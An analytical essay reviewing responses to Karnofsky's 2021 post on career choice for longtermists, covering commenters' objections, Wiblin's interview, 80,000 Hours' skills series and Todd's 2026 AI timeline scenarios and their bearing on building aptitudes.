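Most commenters on *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* liked it, including several who argued with parts of it. They had chosen to read a long post about careers and comment on it, and they mostly drew on their own experience and their friends'. None compared people who followed the advice with people who didn't. Their comments are most useful where they point to a gap in Karnofsky's reasoning or a case that doesn't fit it.

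### Success by ordinary standards

Max Daniel agreed with almost all of the post and suspected that reading something like it in 2016 would have saved him from many mistakes. One lesson he drew was to aim for success by conventional measures and to quit if it doesn't come, even at an organisation that others consider high-impact.

Another commenter, Linch, said this didn't match his experience of longtermists he knew. By his informal count, more than 60 percent of those with doctorates from top universities regretted finishing them, and more than 80 percent of those with medical degrees regretted theirs. He suggested that many of these people do conceptual or empirical research, where conventional success may be a weaker signal than in other work. He also suggested that Karnofsky might have had a higher bar in mind than a doctorate, or that his friends might be wrong to regret their degrees.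 Linch didn't say how many people he counted. Someone can also regret a degree because it took six years, even if doing well in it was good evidence of their ability.

Karnofsky replied that he had meant conventional success as an early sign of fit, not as a recommendation to collect credentials. He is sceptical of advanced degrees for anyone who isn't confident they want a career that requires one. For people who help run organisations, the signs he had in mind were raises, promotions and good relationships with colleagues. But someone researching alone has no employer to promote them, so this part of his reply doesn't address Linch's point about research.

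Daniel then decided he had described his view badly. He now thought people should ask whether they are learning a lot and whether their colleagues would struggle to name anyone better at some particular skill. Some doctoral students could say yes to both, but others have a poor supervisor or spend years on tasks that are too easy or too narrow.

Linch also doubted that people need to spend so many years getting good at something. He argued that in new situations, talented people often do best by dropping everything and working intensely for a short time. His examples included cryptocurrency traders before 2019 and amateurs who forecast the Covid-19 pandemic, though he granted that the mRNA vaccines were an exception. He expected the same flexibility to be useful in a crisis in a longtermist cause. If so, people might prepare better by doing some emergency work in calmer times than by advancing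 steadily in a competitive field.

Karnofsky accepted that people can succeed quickly in new and neglected areas, and counted AI safety research in 2021 as one of them. But he expected a crisis to offer many opportunities that generalists couldn't take. Some would go to senior people in governments and AI companies, and others to researchers who had spent years building a conceptual and empirical understanding of the main risks. He didn't think people needed to practise dropping everything, but he liked the idea of entering a field where people can reach the top quickly, because newcomers there get large responsibilities early.

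### Aiming at the goal

The harshest comment came from someone who had read the post about six months earlier and called it "probably net-negative for my life plans". They had taken it to mean that they could carry on much as before, with slightly more attention to skills such as research or building organisations. They now thought people should first work out what has to happen for the future to go well, and then learn the skills this requires. They doubted that AI alignment would be solved if many people followed their old plan.

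This reader still thought the aptitude approach was probably right for many people. They worried about exceptional people, who might do more good by taking risks that would be bad advice for a large audience, such as founding a startup. They also suggested that anyone who takes a piece of career advice seriously and ends up with roughly the plan they already had should be suspicious. But the reader hadn't reread the post and suspected they were now investing too little in their long-term skills, so their new approach may not have been better.

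Karnofsky had described the same effect to Wiblin and Harris as a benefit. He said he often ends up giving people permission to do what they wanted to anyway. Without it, some people force themselves into a job they have calculated to be high-impact, burn out, and only then look for something they can manage. Both accounts are plausible, since a reader close to burning out may need permission and a comfortable one may need a push. Someone writing for strangers can't tell which kind of reader they have.

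He also told Wiblin that once someone is very good at their work, happy to keep doing it and no longer improving quickly, he advises them to find a way to work on AI. In the post, he says something similar about people who help run organisations, but he doesn't tell researchers when to make such a change.

One commenter who was further into their career thought Karnofsky was "spot-on". They said that most of what people learn in their first years of work has little to do with the topic. For example, someone may get help from a colleague who would have refused three years earlier, because they have since learned how to ask. As a beginner, they would have thought the colleague was simply unwilling. The commenter expected people's potential to contribute to grow massively over the first five to ten years. Most of the commenter's examples involve bosses and colleagues, though, so someone who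 spends those years researching alone would miss much of this learning.

### Who the advice is for

One reader, who supported effective altruism but was ambivalent about longtermism, found the post's framing "somewhat unwelcoming". They thought the first five aptitudes, which include research, were just as useful to people with other priorities. They compared the post to career advice addressed to women even though only a few parts depended on gender.

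Karnofsky said he regretted this and added a link to his explanation near the top of the post. He had written about longtermism because it was his job, and because he thought career choice was probably most frustrating in that field. He suspected that much of the advice would apply more widely but wasn't sure enough to claim it. The same reader asked why he had left out starting a business to make money, since Open Philanthropy existed only because people had become rich and donated their money. Karnofsky replied that he had mentioned startups as a way to learn, but should have been clearer that they can also do good in other ways.

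Another commenter proposed adding negotiation to the list. They imagined an AI company in 2050 that believes it could build a transformative system with 10 to 100 times its current resources, and has to decide what to tell its investors and the American and Chinese governments. Karnofsky liked the idea but thought people mostly develop this skill later in their careers. He had tried to list aptitudes people can test early.

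### Wiblin's challenges

In the August 2021 interview, Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, wondered whether the framework left people with too much work to do. Most of the charity's users wanted to hear which job to take or, failing that, which career path to follow, and aptitudes are broader than either.

Karnofsky answered by describing the career calls he sometimes has. When a caller starts with what they want to be in ten years, he asks which jobs they are considering now, what they have enjoyed and been good at, and what they would do each day in each job. Then he usually recommends the job that fits best over the one the caller has calculated will do more good. This makes the advice concrete for someone with a few job offers and a record of past work, but it helps less with choosing between two kinds of research that the caller has never tried.

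Wiblin also worried about people who won't be exceptional at anything but could be good at something important. If they concentrate on what they do best, they may end up in unimportant work without the benefits of being outstanding. Karnofsky was "a little bit" worried too, but thought his advice would also work at lower levels of ability, because being good is still better than being okay, and people who are good at their work get to know others who are. He admitted he hadn't built a model of this.

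Karnofsky's description of the job market strengthens the worry. He told Wiblin that employers want incredible people far more than merely great ones. If most of the rewards go to top performers, someone who will never be one gives up less by choosing an important field over their best skill. Karnofsky also answered that all the aptitudes on his list are roughly comparable in importance, so the worry applies less to people who choose from the list.

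Wiblin also objected that expertise doesn't always transfer, because employers in AI, biosecurity and international relations often want people who already know the field. Karnofsky agreed that this is true of some work. A policy adviser on AI will eventually need to know a lot about AI, but a good manager may not. Some of the best AI scientists he knew had started in biology or physics and caught up "frighteningly quickly". In the post, he tells new researchers to start with whatever topics they have the energy to write about. He thinks those who succeed have a good chance of a career on some topic in the general area.

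When Wiblin asked for examples of people who had succeeded this way, Karnofsky said it felt like everyone he knew. Wiblin pointed out that he and many of his friends had done well by taking jobs for their impact very early. Karnofsky replied that this was not a huge coincidence. He advises people to join small, growing things, which he considers a great way to prepare for later work. He thought effective altruism was one of them. He also tells people to do what excites them, and he had been very eager to start GiveWell. But if the two approaches often lead to the same choice, these careers don't show which one works better.

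Karnofsky didn't claim to have better evidence. He was "not really sure" why he thought aptitudes were easier to judge, and he said it was hard to have justified empirical beliefs about career choice at all. He also didn't think the question was well posed in general, because the answer depends so much on the person.

### What 80,000 Hours adopted

When a reader asked 80,000 Hours what it thought of the post, a staff member replied that they agreed with the vast majority of Karnofsky's advice on which talents to develop. They thought he might put more weight on personal fit than 80,000 Hours did. They also saw a weakness in 80,000 Hours' own advice, which sorted careers into five very broad categories that readers tended to overlook in favour of its list of priority paths. They liked Karnofsky's more specific list and could imagine adapting some of it.

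80,000 Hours later did something close to this. Hilton (2024), in *80,000 Hours’ new series on building skills*, announced articles on eight sets of skills, each covering how to start learning them and how to judge one's fit. He wrote that discussions with Karnofsky and his post had partly inspired the focus on skills. 80,000 Hours had also found that building useful skills was a good rule of thumb for gaining career capital, meaning anything that puts people in a better position to have an impact later. It launched the series when it did because it thought many readers were underrating career capital. The two lists overlap a good deal:

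| Karnofsky's aptitudes, 2021 | 80,000 Hours' skill sets, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Building and running organisations | Organisation-building |
| Political and bureaucratic work | Policy and political skills |
| Conceptual and empirical research | Research |
| Communicating ideas | Communicating ideas |
| Software engineering | Software and tech skills |
| Information security, entrepreneurship, community building, academia | No separate entry |
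| No separate entry | Engineering, experience with an emerging power, expertise relevant to a top problem |

80,000 Hours kept research as a single entry, as Karnofsky had. It also added expertise relevant to a top problem, which accommodated Wiblin's point that some knowledge is specific to one cause. Its adoption of the idea is some evidence that experienced advisers found it useful. But the advisers were not entirely independent of Karnofsky, because Open Philanthropy, which he ran when he wrote the post, was 80,000 Hours' largest funder in 2021.

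80,000 Hours had also seen people take this kind of advice too far. Wiblin said some readers who could already have become AI safety researchers went into consulting instead, to build career capital. The charity then started telling people to take the job they ultimately wanted if they could already get it. Karnofsky generally agreed, but would still tell someone who loved statistics to choose it over AI, because it might make them a better AI researcher later.

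### Whether there is still time to build an aptitude

That advice assumes there will be time later. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios. In the fastest, AI can do AI research within a couple of years, and AI that can do most jobs follows by about 2030. In the middle scenario, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving fairly soon, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

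Todd said that the more time people have, the more they gain from building career capital and exploring. Some people argue that everyone should plan for the fastest scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would count for more. Todd's counterexample was a student who might not even graduate before it arrives. He guessed that someone with ten years in government could do 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore thinks that younger people should generally plan for the middle scenario, and that established people can focus on the fastest because they have less to gain from further preparation.

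Suppose a graduate would be ten times as useful after ten years of preparation. Waiting is then better if they think there is more than a 10 percent chance that their work will still matter as much by then. For an established official who would become only 1.2 times as useful, a figure invented for this example, the chance would have to be above 83 percent. But ten years of preparation starting in 2026 would end in 2036, and even in Todd's middle scenario AI starts doing AI research before then. A student who plans for that scenario has perhaps five years to prepare, and can't count on becoming ten times as useful.

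This is a change from 2024, when Hilton wrote that whether to do a doctorate in machine learning didn't depend much on when one expected advanced AI to arrive. Todd said that most people shouldn't act as if only the next three years matter, but he saw a case for much more urgency than ten years earlier. He thinks people can move into work on AI risk within months by taking a short course, talking to people in the field, applying widely and producing a piece of work to show employers. He advises those who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill, which they can do in a startup, in government or in another cause.

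The last part is close to what Karnofsky advised in 2021, but takes much less time. His part-time test for researchers takes two to three years and only shows whether they are on track.

Todd's history also complicates the case for choosing an aptitude before a cause. Around 2016, 80,000 Hours told readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. Those who did now often hold senior positions in the field, and Todd almost wishes he had joined them. Karnofsky, by contrast, was glad not to have gone into AI at twenty-three, before deep learning took off. They may both be right, because how good a cause is for starting a career can change greatly from one decade to the next.

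Another of Todd's examples fits Karnofsky's advice better. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford and wanted to continue, but couldn't see how to have much impact that way. She worked on evidence-based policy, then moved into AI ethics and policy, and came to lead the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

AI may also change which aptitudes are worth having. According to Qureshi's (2026) summary of the interview, Todd expects several kinds of skill to gain value, including those that are hard to automate fully, such as judgement calls in messy situations, and those that make AI systems more useful. He suggests "riding the wave" of whatever is most valuable at the time, rather than looking for a permanent answer. Karnofsky also expects people to change direction, but he told Wiblin that an aptitude would stay with them throughout their careers,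 whatever cause they chose. This is less reassuring if AI can take over the work that uses the aptitude.

If AI takes over well-defined tasks first, researchers who choose experimental work because they can see whether they are succeeding may be training for work that will soon need fewer people. Deciding which questions are worth asking may need people for longer, but beginners will find it harder to tell whether they are any good at it.
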